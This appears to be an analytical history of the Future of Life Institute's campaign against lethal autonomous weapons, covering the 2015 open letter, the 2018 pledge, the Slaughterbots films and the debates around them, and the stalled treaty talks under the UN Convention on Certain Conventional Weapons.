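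The campaign against autonomous weapons predates FLI. In February 2013, Human Rights Watch asked Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, to support a new campaign against "killer robots". Russell (2022) recalls suggesting that computer scientists could begin with a professional code of conduct against designing algorithms that can decide to kill humans. A coalition of groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots that April, almost a year before FLI was founded.

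In 2015 Russell spoke in Geneva to the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons and decide by consensus. He appealed to their self-interest, arguing that these weapons would become cheap weapons of mass destruction and so endanger even the strongest countries. The ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela were delighted, but the Americans and British were not. Russell concluded that presentations alone would not be enough for him and his allies in AI to succeed.

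He had in mind a precedent from 1966, when a group of American biologists and chemists wrote to warn President Lyndon Johnson that biological weapons, once perfected, would become cheap and widespread. Richard Nixon renounced the weapons in 1969, convinced that they would make the United States less secure. The scientists' letter was presumably only one influence on him.

### Who signed in 2015

Russell and Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, announced an open letter on autonomous weapons on 28 July 2015, at a large AI conference in Buenos Aires. GBH's *Researchers warn against autonomous weapons arms race* (2015) credits Russell with the idea and FLI with organising it. Tegmark's *Open letter on AI weapons* (2015) says only that FLI "helped organize" it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), FLI hosted the text,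 verified the signatures, managed the list and referred journalists to Walsh. FLI therefore deserves more credit for the letter's reach than for its argument.

At the launch, Tegmark counted over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 other people as signatories. A copy of the letter from Stop Killer Robots (2015) gives 2,981 researchers and 17,190 others, and Russell later gave 4,667 and nearly 27,000. Researchers made up roughly one signatory in seven in each count. The researchers, who mattered most for the campaign's purpose, included Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and 14 current or former presidents of AI and robotics organisations. Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak brought publicity.

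### The case for a ban before the weapons spread

The signatories' example of an autonomous weapon was an armed quadcopter that searches for people who meet certain criteria and kills them. They excluded cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones because people choose the targets.

They began by arguing that autonomous weapons were feasible "within years, not decades". Many arms control experts disagreed, and some had insisted it would take 20 to 30 years. Russell's robotics colleagues told him "18 months, tops". Russell reasoned that the parts already existed, since small drones could fly through narrow gaps and the software in self-driving cars could track pedestrians. A weapon is also easier to build than a self-driving car in one respect, because the car must not make mistakes, while an army might accept a weapon that works 80 per cent of the time, or could send three to make up for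 failures.

The signatories argued that, unlike nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons need no expensive or hard-to-get materials. Every significant military power could therefore mass-produce them cheaply, and they would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". The signatories thought a global arms race was "virtually inevitable" if any major power pushed ahead. They expected the weapons to reach the black market soon, and then terrorists, dictators and warlords, who could use them for assassinations or to kill members of one ethnic group.

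The signatories wanted a ban in advance because a treaty can do little about weapons already in circulation once factories are producing them in large numbers. They acknowledged the familiar dispute over whether robots would spare soldiers' lives or make governments readier to go to war, but set it aside. Their argument was about who would end up with the weapons, so even someone who believed a responsible army would use them well could accept it.

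They also had a professional interest. They wrote that most AI researchers had no wish to build weapons and did not want others to tarnish the field and provoke a public backlash. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) raises an updated version of this worry, that governments will restrict the movement of researchers, research and AI services to gain a military advantage.

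The letter ends with a call for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". It does not define "offensive" or "meaningful", and governments disagreed about what "autonomous" meant. CNAS (2015), a Washington think tank, pointed out that some participants at the UN meeting that year argued that existing systems already counted as autonomous, while Britain held that such weapons "do not and may never" exist. Vague wording probably helped attract signatures, as it had with FLI's research letter that January, but it left diplomats to settle the definitions, the hardest part of drafting a treaty.

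### Existing law and civilian lives

Governments that opposed a treaty, mainly the United States and Russia, argued that a ban was unnecessary because international humanitarian law already forbids attacks on civilians and weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. Supporters of the weapons also argued that people would still be accountable for a machine's mistakes, because a court could try anyone who launched it with criminal intent or criminal negligence.

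That is a reasonable answer to people who worry about accidents, and Russell came to think the early campaigners had made a strategic mistake by focusing on accidental targeting. It is a weaker answer to the 2015 letter, because humanitarian law regulates how armies fight and does little to stop a cheap weapon from spreading to people who ignore the law. Terrorists would ignore a ban too, but the signatories hoped that if states never mass-produced the weapons, there would be far fewer to steal or buy.

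The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued against a ban on moral grounds, first in IEEE Spectrum's *Warfighting Robots Could Reduce Civilian Casualties* and again in his half of a debate, Communications of the ACM's *The Case For Banning Killer Robots*. He argued that human soldiers have a dismal record of killing civilians out of fear, revenge and frustration, or because they see what they expect to see, as when the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when a target is uncertain. It could also report war crimes by the soldiers beside it. Arkin reasoned that if robots could eventually follow the laws of war better than people do, more innocent people would die under a ban.

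Arkin imagined using robots only for narrow missions, such as clearing rooms or countering snipers, mostly in wars between states, where they would meet fewer civilians. He favoured a moratorium on developing and deploying the weapons until researchers knew whether the benefits were real. His position was closer to the letter's than his titles suggest, since both sides wanted governments to hold off, but Arkin would have lifted the restriction if the research went well. The New Republic's *Armed Robots* likewise calls it "especially pernicious" to ban research before anyone knows what it might offer.

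Russell replied that Arkin's argument works only if armies use autonomous weapons much as they now use drones. If a robot killed half as many civilians per attack as a human pilot, but its low price and the absence of risk to soldiers led to four times as many attacks, civilian deaths would double. Nobody knew either number in 2015, so the disagreement was partly about predictions. Arkin compared the robot with a soldier on the same mission, while Russell asked how many missions there would be and who would order them.

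Galliott (2015), a robotics researcher who had once supported the campaign against autonomous weapons, was harsher. In *Why we should welcome 'killer robots', not ban them*, he called the letter "misguided and perhaps even reckless". Walsh replied in The Conversation with *We should not dismiss the dangers of killer robots so quickly*, saying that he disagreed profoundly but welcomed the chance to argue the points in detail.

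### Could anyone check?

The signatories' point about materials also weakens their case. Inspectors can look for uranium and the plants that enrich it, but a weapon that needs only common parts and software will be easy for a country to hide, as well as quick to spread.

Ryan Gariepy of the Canadian company Clearpath Robotics, an early corporate supporter of a ban, said in IEEE Spectrum's *Industry Urges United Nations to Ban Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that he had not found any feature that both separates fully autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones and is easy for an outsider to audit. A drone that needs a person's approval might no longer need it after a software update. Mary-Anne Williams, an Australian roboticist who had signed the 2015 letter, called enforcement "highly problematic" and worried that countries that obeyed a ban would be vulnerable to those that did not.

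Lamberth and Scharre (2023), quoting earlier research, explain that the openness that proves a country is keeping an agreement may also reveal weaknesses that a rival could exploit. With autonomous weapons, an inspector might need to see the targeting software, which few armies would show to an enemy.

Altmann's *Verification Is Possible* (2024) proposed checking attacks rather than weapons. Armed uncrewed vehicles would keep secure records, which could later help prove that a person had controlled a particular strike. This would avoid the need to inspect every drone. But it would reveal a violation only after the attack, which might do little to deter a state that was losing a war.

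FLI put more faith in stigma. In *AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN* (Cussins, 2017), Tegmark pointed out that some countries had cheated on the ban on biological weapons, yet almost no bioterror attacks occur and almost all biotechnology funding is civilian. A ban can do some good without being airtight. But the comparison makes FLI's case look stronger than it is, because Nixon thought the United States would be safer without biological weapons, and military planners rarely say that about autonomous ones. A long-time supporter of a ban also conceded in *Communications of the ACM* that autonomous weapons do not fit traditional arms control well, "or perhaps at all", partly because many people consider some uses of them morally acceptable.

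### The company founders' letter

In August 2017, 116 founders of AI and robotics companies from 26 countries signed a second letter, addressed to the parties to the CCW. Walsh was a key organiser and announced it at a conference in Melbourne, though people often attribute it to FLI, which hosts a copy. The Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017) directs new signatories to Walsh's university email address. Gariepy signed first, and the others included Musk, Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind and Yoshua Bengio.

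Walsh wanted to show that industry shared the researchers' concerns, and to embarrass governments. A new group of government experts was due to meet that day to discuss the weapons, but the UN had cancelled the meeting because a few states had not paid their contributions. Walsh put the missing sum at a few hundred thousand dollars.

The founders asked governments to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers" and offered their engineers' technical advice, but they did not ask for a ban. The word "ban" comes from the press release, which FLI reposted as *Killer robots* (2017). Fortune called the letter "more circumspect" than the release but still used "Total Ban" in its headline. Some of the founders may have wanted a ban, as Walsh and Gariepy did, but signing the letter does not prove it.

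In the press release, Walsh credited the 2015 letter with helping to push the issue up the UN's agenda and begin formal talks. It may have helped, though CCW states had started discussing the weapons informally in 2014, before the letter. The offer of advice was arguably more useful than another warning. *Manifestos and open letters*, a 2018 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reported that only a few delegations had technical experts in AI or robotics and concluded that "statements of alarm are not enough".

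In November 2017, over 200 Canadian scientists and over 100 Australian scientists wrote to their prime ministers in support of a ban on autonomous weapons. FLI released its film *Slaughterbots* the same week.

### From a request to a promise

A researcher who signs a request to governments gives up very little. If governments agree, the resulting rule can bind everyone, including companies that never signed, but the request has no effect if they do nothing. A pledge about one's own conduct takes effect at once, without waiting for diplomats, but it binds only the people who sign it, so a rival can take a contract they turn down.

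FLI organised such a promise in 2018, the *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge*. Tegmark announced it on 18 July at an AI conference in Stockholm and praised AI leaders for moving "from talk to action". Signatories promise to "neither participate in nor support" developing, making, trading or using such weapons, and they ask governments for strong laws against them. The pledge was close to the code of conduct that Russell had first suggested to Human Rights Watch.

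According to Conn's *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge* (2018), more than 160 organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed the pledge at its launch. The pledge's page now shows 5,218 signatures. Google DeepMind, Clearpath and University College London signed as organisations. The promise was easy to keep for some signatories listed on the Future of Life Institute's website, such as the Sisters of St. Francis, a student branch of Amnesty in Liverpool and a solar energy company. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI are not among the organisations. Jeff Dean, who led AI research at Google, signed as an individual, so his signature did not commit the company.

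The pledge covers every stage from development to use, but the signatories agreed to no monitoring, reporting or penalties, and nobody is responsible for deciding whether one of them has broken it. They also left "support" undefined. A company that sells cloud computing or a general language model to an army may never learn what the army builds with it, and *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation* warns that autonomous weapons can use AI models first developed for civilians. Conn's announcement limited the term "lethal autonomous weapons" to systems in which no person makes the final decision to kill. Under that definition, a company could supply software that picks hundreds of targets a day without breaking the pledge, as long as a soldier approves each one, however quickly.

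Researchers had more direct power over institutions that needed their cooperation. In March 2018 Walsh learned that KAIST, a leading South Korean university, planned to open an AI weapons laboratory with an arms company. He organised a boycott by more than 50 researchers from 30 countries. In less than a week, KAIST promised not to work on autonomous weapons that lacked meaningful human control (Davey, 2018, *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*). The boycott got a faster answer than a request from 20,000 people had, though KAIST was a much weaker opponent than the US government.

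### What researchers thought of weapons work

The 2015 signatories had said that most AI researchers did not want to build weapons. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues later provided some evidence in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). In September and October 2019 they emailed 3,030 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 524 completed at least part of the survey. Each respondent considered two of three kinds of military work, chosen at random, and rated how much they would support other researchers in their country doing each one.

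| Kind of work | Average rating, from −2 (strongly oppose) to +2 (strongly support) | Strongly opposed | Opponents who would do nothing if their employer took it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal autonomous weapons | −1.3 | 58% | Under 1% |
| Surveillance for intelligence agencies | −0.3 | 20% | 3.5% |
| Military logistics | +0.5 | 6% | 7.5% |

The respondents objected much more to lethal autonomous weapons than to military work in general, a distinction that FLI's letter and pledge also make. Overall, 31 per cent said they would resign or threaten to resign if their organisation decided to work on such weapons, and 25 per cent said they would speak out publicly. These figures are probably too high as predictions, because people find it easier to threaten resignation in a survey than at work. The response rate was only 17 per cent, and respondents were more likely than non-respondents to be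 academics.

None of this shows that FLI's letters changed anyone's mind. Zhang and colleagues asked about weapons once, four years after the first letter, and had no earlier result to compare with. For AI safety they did have one, a 2016 survey in which 49 per cent of researchers wanted the field to give it more priority. The figure was 68 per cent in 2019, although the two surveys defined AI safety differently. Even a similar rise in opposition to weapons would have had several possible causes, including the well-publicised protests at Google in 2018. Researchers also probably signed the letters because they already opposed the weapons. The survey supports FLI's description of the field, and if that description was right, FLI had many sympathetic researchers to recruit.

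### Google, Anthropic and the limits of a promise

By April 2018, more than 3,100 Google employees had signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse images from drones. That June, a month before FLI announced its pledge, Google published AI principles in which it ruled out developing AI for weapons, and it decided not to renew its Maven contract. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, 59 per cent of researchers supported that decision and 9 per cent opposed it. Google's employees influenced the decision much more than FLI did, since they could refuse to do the work.

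In February 2025, less than seven years after making the commitment, Google removed the passage on weapons from its principles. Hassabis, who had signed both the 2015 letter and the pledge, co-wrote the announcement with James Manyika, a senior Google executive. They argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work on AI that supports national security with governments that share their values. By then Google had merged DeepMind, which had also signed the pledge, with its other main AI research team, and the merged organisation was making Google's most advanced models.

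Removing the general rule against weapons from the principles did not in itself break DeepMind's pledge, which was to stay away from lethal autonomous weapons specifically. Outsiders could see that the rule was gone because the principles were public, but they have no comparable way to check whether DeepMind is keeping its pledge.

A year later, a company that was not on FLI's list faced harsher consequences for a similar restriction. In February 2026, the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, demanded that Anthropic let it use its Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to permit mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department declared the company a supply chain risk, a designation that Anthropic challenged in court.

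Anthropic's position was narrower than the pledge. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected that current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, but accepted that national defence might one day require such weapons. The pledge's signatories had agreed that people should "never" delegate the decision to kill to a machine. But Anthropic's restriction had a practical effect that the pledge lacked, because it applied to a product the military was already using.

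Tegmark responded on 27 February with a statement that the Future of Life Institute published. He argued that people's safety and rights should not be "at the mercy of a company's internal policy" and called on lawmakers to write the restrictions into law.

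## The film Slaughterbots and the dispute over its claims

By 2017 Stuart Russell had decided that the researchers' letters and presentations were not getting through to people in power. He told Crowder (2017), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, about a meeting with a very senior US Defense Department official. The official said with a straight face that he had consulted his experts and that there was no risk of autonomous weapons taking over the world like Skynet, the rogue computer network in the *Terminator* films. Russell was instead worried that weapons that need no operator can kill on a huge scale, because an attacker can launch as many as they can buy. He thought a short film would make this clear.

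Russell wrote a one-page outline and happened to meet some people who could turn it into a film. They rewrote most of it. Once they had roughly agreed on a script, FLI paid for the production. As with the 2015 letter, the idea came from Russell, also one of FLI's scientific advisers, and FLI made it possible and publicised it.

*Slaughterbots* lasts just under eight minutes and begins with a product launch. The chief executive of a fictional company, StratoEnergetics, shows an audience a drone that fits in his palm, recognises faces and carries a small explosive charge. It attacks a mannequin on stage. He declares nuclear weapons obsolete and says that $25 million will buy enough drones to kill half a city. Later, drones get into the US Capitol and kill senators from only one party, and others hunt down students who have shared certain political posts. Nobody in the film knows who sent them.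 The film-makers generated every drone by computer, including the one in the executive's hand.

Russell appears for about the last forty seconds. He says that the film is "more than just speculation" (quoted in Common Dreams, 2017) because it shows existing technologies combined and made smaller. He adds that AI could bring enormous benefits, even in defence, but that letting machines choose to kill people would be "devastating to our security and freedom".

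FLI released the film as the CCW's first formal talks on autonomous weapons opened in Geneva on 13 November 2017. Russell presented it there at an event hosted by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, according to Cussins. Delegates from more than 70 countries were in the city that week, but they agreed only to keep talking, which *Governing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2017) reported with some disappointment.

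### Counting the views

The film spread much further online. It had over 2 million views by 22 December 2017, according to Paul Scharre, a critic of the film. Davey put the figure at about 60 million by the end of April 2018, and FLI's press release *Slaughterbots Sequel Warns of Widespread Proliferation of Lethal AI Unless UN Acts* (2021) put it at over 70 million by November 2021. FLI now says over 100 million. Scharre's figure probably covers only YouTube, while FLI's figures probably include other platforms, which may explain the jump from 2 million to 60 million in four months. FLI does not explain how it counted.

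If FLI's figures are roughly right, about six-sevenths of the film's views in its first four years came in the first six months. This burst of attention was well timed, since it coincided with the start of formal talks.

The film's view count is weak evidence of its influence, because some platforms count a view after a few seconds and one person can watch several times. It also doesn't measure whether viewers believed or remembered the film, or whether any of them had influence over a government's position on a treaty. The hundreds of news articles that discussed the film are better evidence. So is the link Andrew Yang posted to it during his campaign for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination, in which he called for a global ban on killer robots. However, Yang did not win, and a candidate's link to a film is far from a change in policy.

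### Scharre's objections

The most thorough criticism came from Scharre, a former US Army Ranger at the think tank CNAS who had led the Pentagon working group that drafted US policy on autonomous weapons. In *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (IEEE Spectrum, 2017), he wrote that the film worked well as propaganda but failed "miserably" as an argument for a ban.

He accepted that the basic technology existed. His objection was to four further assumptions, which Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes in full:

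- Governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones to use as weapons of mass destruction.
- There are no effective defences against them.
- Governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists can launch large, coordinated attacks.

Scharre thought these ranged from "questionable, at best, to completely fanciful". Russell and FLI's Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark replied in the same magazine on 23 January 2018. According to Turchin's summary in *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, they argued that countries might well have reasons to build large drone forces, that small drones are hard to defend against, and that terrorists could obtain and coordinate many drones. They still found it plausible that autonomous weapons could become weapons of mass destruction.

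Scharre wrote again in February, and said he wanted to show readers where the two sides differed rather than win the argument. He wrote that they agreed on what was technically feasible, and that their disagreements had as much to do with "sociology, politics, and how human institutions react to technology" (excerpted in CNAS, 2018). That seems right, and it makes the dispute unusually easy to check against later events, because armies have since used small drones on a scale neither side had seen.

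### The parts and the finished weapon

Russell told Crowder that the weapon in the film needed a good deal of engineering but no research breakthroughs. He thought that within a few months his field could build a single drone that would fly into a building, find a particular person and hand them a rose. He guessed that a country could develop a weapon that could be mass-produced in less than two years if it put in an effort like the Manhattan Project.

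Three years after the film, a commenter on the EA Forum post *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety* pointed out that nobody seemed to be publicly developing drones like those it showed. The commenter took this as a sign that they were harder to build, or less useful, than FLI had suggested.

Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, which works on catastrophic risks from AI, thinks that most of the necessary technology now exists and that the remaining work is to put it together. But he reports that people still pilot most of the small attack drones in Ukraine, with software taking over only for the final stretch. Soldiers have to tell a camouflaged friend from an enemy and avoid decoys, which they still do much better than machines.

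So Russell was right about the parts. His two-year estimate is harder to judge, because it assumed a crash programme and no country is known to have run one. The film gives no hint of that condition, so a viewer could easily have come away expecting such drones within a few years.

### As many as you want

Russell's main argument was that autonomous weapons could kill on a large scale without needing a person to operate each one. He told Crowder that once a machine can decide to kill, "you can have as much death as you want." He compared the weapons to Google, which can serve a billion customers without a billion employees because software can repeat a task as often as its owner wants.

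He did not think this applied to small attacks, because somebody with a few dozen drones might as well use human pilots, who were still more effective. Autonomy becomes necessary only when an attacker wants to use tens of thousands of drones. The film's warning therefore depends on mass production, which in practice requires a state to build the weapons or allow a company to do so.

Scharre's position was closer to Russell's than the titles of the articles suggest. Scharre thought nothing could keep crude autonomous weapons away from terrorists, since anyone could adapt a hobby drone. Russell agreed that small numbers of such weapons would become easier to make. They disagreed about whether states would build huge arsenals for killing people indiscriminately, and whether weapons from those arsenals would reach terrorists.

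States have since built small attack drones in enormous numbers. According to Choussat, drones costing about $500 have become central to the war in Ukraine, and drone strikes cause 80 per cent of casualties. This supports Russell's claims about production and cost, but gives much less support to the idea of a weapon of mass destruction. CNAS (2024) described the explosive drones that pilots fly by video link as essentially very cheap antitank weapons that mainly extend the reach of ground forces. Their small payloads limit how much they can destroy. Because most of them still have a pilot, the war has not tested Russell's claim that a few people could direct thousands of killings.

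Choussat says most countries have not built anything closer to the film's weapon because armies want to hit particular targets and have little use for a drone that attacks whoever it finds. He expects such a weapon to appeal more to rogue states that want a deterrent and lack nuclear weapons, or that want to arm terrorist groups. He takes the danger very seriously but presents it as a future one.

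Terrorist attacks have so far also been closer to Scharre's forecast than to the film. In *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018), he mentioned two recent attacks by non-state groups, one with 13 homemade drones on a Russian air base in Syria and one with three remote-controlled boats on a Saudi-flagged oil tanker. He predicted larger, more frequent attacks with more autonomy, but doubted that these groups would reach a scale that justified the term "weapons of mass destruction". By contrast, the Combating Terrorism Center's *On the Horizon* argues that the war in Ukraine has shown that coordinated swarms can overwhelm defences, and it predicts a new wave of drone terrorism as a result. Both are forecasts, and FLI's film may look more accurate in ten years than it does now.

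Few drone attacks would count as an existential risk. Turchin, who writes about global catastrophes and was more alarmed by drones than most, concluded that swarms alone were unlikely to threaten human survival, though they could contribute to a collapse of civilisation during a world war. He mentions that some people in AI safety considered autonomous weapons a distraction from superintelligence, which would mean that FLI's most successful piece of publicity addressed the wrong problem.

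### Killing selected people

The film's most disturbing scenes show targeted killing more than mass destruction. The drones kill the senators and students because of their politics and leave other people in the same building alone. Scharre used this against FLI, writing that the drones were fairly discriminate, so it was unclear whether a ban would cover them. This was a reasonable point about drafting, since the campaigners had not settled on a definition, but it hardly makes the weapons less frightening.

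Scharre was more sympathetic in *On Lethal Autonomous Weapons with Paul Scharre* (2020), an episode of FLI's podcast. When dictators order their security forces to fire on civilians, the soldiers sometimes refuse, as some did when communist governments fell in eastern Europe. Autonomous weapons could remove that check. Scharre called this concern "very, very valid". A government needs neither tens of thousands of drones nor a technical breakthrough to murder its opponents, so most of his objections to the film don't apply to this argument. FLI might have done better to rely more on this argument and less on comparisons with nuclear weapons.

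### Chicken wire

The fictional executive boasts that nothing can stop his drones. When Crowder asked whether this was just salesmanship, Russell laughed at first ("he would say that—wouldn't he?") but then largely agreed, saying he knew of no effective countermeasures. The US Navy had a laser that could shoot down one fairly large drone at a time, but he suspected it would be little use against a big swarm. The Defense Department had been looking for something better for over a decade.

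Scharre called the idea that people would be helpless a "farce". The US government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam, hack or trap small drones, and even chicken wire could defeat the ones in the film. In the film, larger drones blast holes in walls so that small ones can get in, but he thought several layers of defence would deal with this.

The war in Ukraine has made the chicken wire remark seem more plausible than it did at the time. Choussat describes miles-long corridors of netting that cover roads and even parts of cities. People there are not defenceless against drones, since jamming, guns, interceptor drones and nets stop 75 per cent of some types from reaching their targets.

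But the drones that get through have changed the war, and defences have proved costly and patchy. Scharre later acknowledged part of this when he told AUSA, an association that supports the US Army, that the military lacked readily available tools against drones. He said its radars and air defences had been built for other targets, and it needed a way to destroy cheap drones without spending far more than they cost.

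Autonomy would also weaken jamming, one of the best defences. Jamming works by cutting the link between a drone and its pilot, or by confusing its satellite navigation. A drone that does its own steering and targeting has no link to a pilot to cut. When Crowder suggested in 2017 that one swarm could be used to fight another, Russell replied that the defending drones would have to be in place almost everywhere that someone might attack. A state can protect a base or a parliament in this way, but it would struggle to protect every street and lecture hall. Scharre was right that countermeasures would exist and work, but Russell was right that they would leave most civilians exposed.

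### The comparison with chemical weapons

Scharre's last major objection was that a treaty would not help. In an interview quoted in Slashdot's *'Don't Fear the Robopocalypse'*, he said a reasonably competent programmer could build a crude autonomous weapon in a garage, so he considered the idea of keeping the underlying technology out of people's hands "really naive and not very realistic". By December 2021, he was saying that over 100 countries and non-state groups already had drones, in an article excerpted by CNAS (2021).

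Russell had already given Crowder his answer. As in the 2015 letter, a treaty was meant to prevent mass production, and his model was the Chemical Weapons Convention. Chemical weapons are extremely low-tech, and anyone can find recipes online, but he said nobody was mass-producing them. Small-scale cheating continued, as in Syria, but the treaty kept large quantities off the market.

The Chemical Weapons Convention relies partly on industry. A chemical company that receives an order for 500 tons of a weapon ingredient has to find out who the customer is. Russell wanted drone manufacturers to check their customers and report large orders too. He contrasted this with the biological weapons treaty, which he thought suffered badly from its lack of verification. He later told Breaking Defense (2019) that inspectors, perhaps modelled on those who enforce the chemical weapons treaty, could detect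 secret attempts at mass production.

This is a better argument than the one Scharre attacked, but the comparison has two weaknesses. Drones have many ordinary civilian and military uses, so a large order may be innocent, and Choussat finds no clear point in their development at which a government could step in. Syria's government also went on using chemical weapons after joining the convention, so Russell somewhat overstated the response when he said that other countries came down "extremely hard" on it.

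The other weakness is that chemical weapons are hard to spread over a wide area and of limited use to an army. Small drones have proved extremely useful, and governments that rely on them will want to make them harder to jam. The war has therefore made the film's subject look more serious and a ban harder to achieve. The film was meant to win support for a ban, but a contributor to Lawfare who accepted that such drones would be easy to mass-produce concluded that autonomous weapons were inevitable.

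Scharre became more willing to concede that the other side had a case. On FLI's podcast he explained that armies could lawfully use landmines if they marked and recorded their minefields, but many countries scattered mines from the air. Campaigners concluded that armies could not be trusted with mines at all. He called the same argument about autonomous weapons "pretty reasonable and defensible" but did not adopt it.

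In December 2017 Russell put the chance of a ban within ten years at less than even. He thought it might be possible to ban weapons aimed at people while still allowing autonomy in submarine warfare or combat between aircraft, where the danger of mass killing was smaller.

### Whether such films change minds

Most people seem to have opposed autonomous weapons before FLI made its film. In January 2017, Ipsos found that 56 per cent of respondents across 23 countries opposed using them in war. In December 2018, a year after the film, the figure was 61 per cent across 26 countries. The five-point rise cannot safely be attributed to *Slaughterbots*, because the list of countries had changed and Google employees had protested publicly against military AI in the meantime. In early 2021 the figure was again 61 per cent, across 28 countries.

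Polls like these may measure weak opinions. Michael Horowitz, an American political scientist, found in an experiment that describing circumstances where autonomous weapons might be useful affected how many people supported them. Charli Carpenter of the University of Massachusetts complained in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, that his scenarios all favoured the weapons. She thought that people's unprompted answers were the best guide to what they believed. Horowitz replied on the same blog, in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), that his study was not biased, and that many people have not formed an opinion, which makes their answers to open questions unstable. If he was right, a vivid film could change many people's views, but so could a vivid argument for the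 weapons.

Campaigners had a reputation for frightening the public, partly because of the phrase "killer robots". When Carpenter varied the wording of a survey to test the phrase's effect, Americans were about equally likely to support a campaign to stop "killer robots" and a campaign to ban "fully autonomous weapons". She concluded that campaigners were using a fear that people already had. Peter Lee of the University of Portsmouth criticised the film itself, warning in The Conversation's *Should we fear the rise of drone assassins?* that it risked causing panic and distress.

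The study closest to FLI's method is a survey experiment by Kevin Young and Carpenter, published in 2018, which tested whether science fiction affects what people think about banning autonomous weapons. The researchers asked respondents about the weapons and about the films they had seen, and reminded some of them of science fiction before asking about the weapons. People who had watched more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and the reminder strengthened this link among the keenest viewers. However, the researchers had not assigned anyone to watch the films, so people who already feared such machines may have chosen to watch more of them.

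*It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments on dystopian fiction, which is much closer to *Slaughterbots*. The stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence, but there was no evidence that they reduced trust in politics or people's belief that they could influence it. Fiction can therefore shift political attitudes, though perhaps in directions an arms control campaigner would not choose. None of these researchers tested *Slaughterbots*, and their results don't show whether an eight-minute film has a lasting effect.

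### The later films

FLI released a sequel, *Slaughterbots – if human: kill()*, on 30 November 2021, two weeks before a major CCW conference. It got over 2 million YouTube views in about a week. In the press release, FLI responded to critics who had called the first film unrealistic by saying that "slaughterbots have been used on the battlefield". FLI was probably referring to a UN report on Libya's civil war, which suggested that an autonomous weapon might have attacked people there in 2020. But that weapon was far larger than the drones in the film, and the report did not establish that it had killed anyone on its own. FLI had also broadened the term "slaughterbots" to cover any weapon that selects and kills people without human intervention, which made the first film's prediction much easier to fulfil.

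The sequel's request was clearer than the original's. FLI backed the International Committee of the Red Cross's call for a treaty prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people and regulating others. This was close to the partial ban that Russell had thought possible in 2017, and diplomats could at least start drafting it. FLI used the name again in March 2025 for *Slaughterbots and the urgent fight to stop them*, after three years of news about small armed drones in Ukraine.

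## The treaty talks in Geneva and New York

FLI aimed its letters and films mainly at the governments that meet in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). States adopted the convention in 1980 to restrict weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. Most of its rules on particular weapons are in separate protocols. The five so far cover subjects such as blinding lasers and explosives left behind after a war. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons have mostly wanted a sixth, but states have not added a protocol since 2003.

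### One objection is enough

The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a text passes only if nobody objects. Many international bodies vote when they fail to reach consensus, but the CCW's parties do not vote, even on procedure, as Løvold (2026) explains in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*. Magnus Løvold writes for the newsletter of Lex International, an advocacy group that wants binding rules, so his detailed reports on the talks come from one side of the argument.

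Russia showed how far this power extends in November 2026. The EU, which attends as an observer, kept using its speaking time to condemn the war in Ukraine. Annoyed, Russia demanded that observers speak only at the end of the day and that any party be able to cut them off. The United States and other countries objected, and two annual meetings on mines and explosive remnants of war ended without adopting an agenda.

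A new protocol would bind only the countries that ratified it, so Russia or the United States could in principle let the others write one and stay out. Both have preferred to block it, probably because they expect that a protocol would set a standard for judging their conduct even if they didn't join, as campaigners hope. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, whom Løvold quotes, argues that consensus in the CCW was once an aspiration but has become a requirement, which gives "disproportionate leverage" to anyone willing to withhold agreement.

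### From informal talks to a deadline

States began discussing autonomous weapons informally under the CCW in 2014. In 2016 they set up a group of governmental experts, which first met in November 2017, the week FLI released *Slaughterbots*. Eighty-two countries took part in its next meeting, in April 2018. Davey counted 26 states in favour of a ban, while France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States rejected negotiations on new law. China was among the 26, but it wanted to ban only the use of fully autonomous weapons, not their development.

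In 2019 the parties endorsed 11 non-binding guiding principles, including that international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, that people remain responsible for decisions to use them, and that rules should not hold back peaceful technology. Any one of more than 120 governments can block a text, which favours uncontroversial wording even more than FLI's 90 per cent threshold did at Asilomar.

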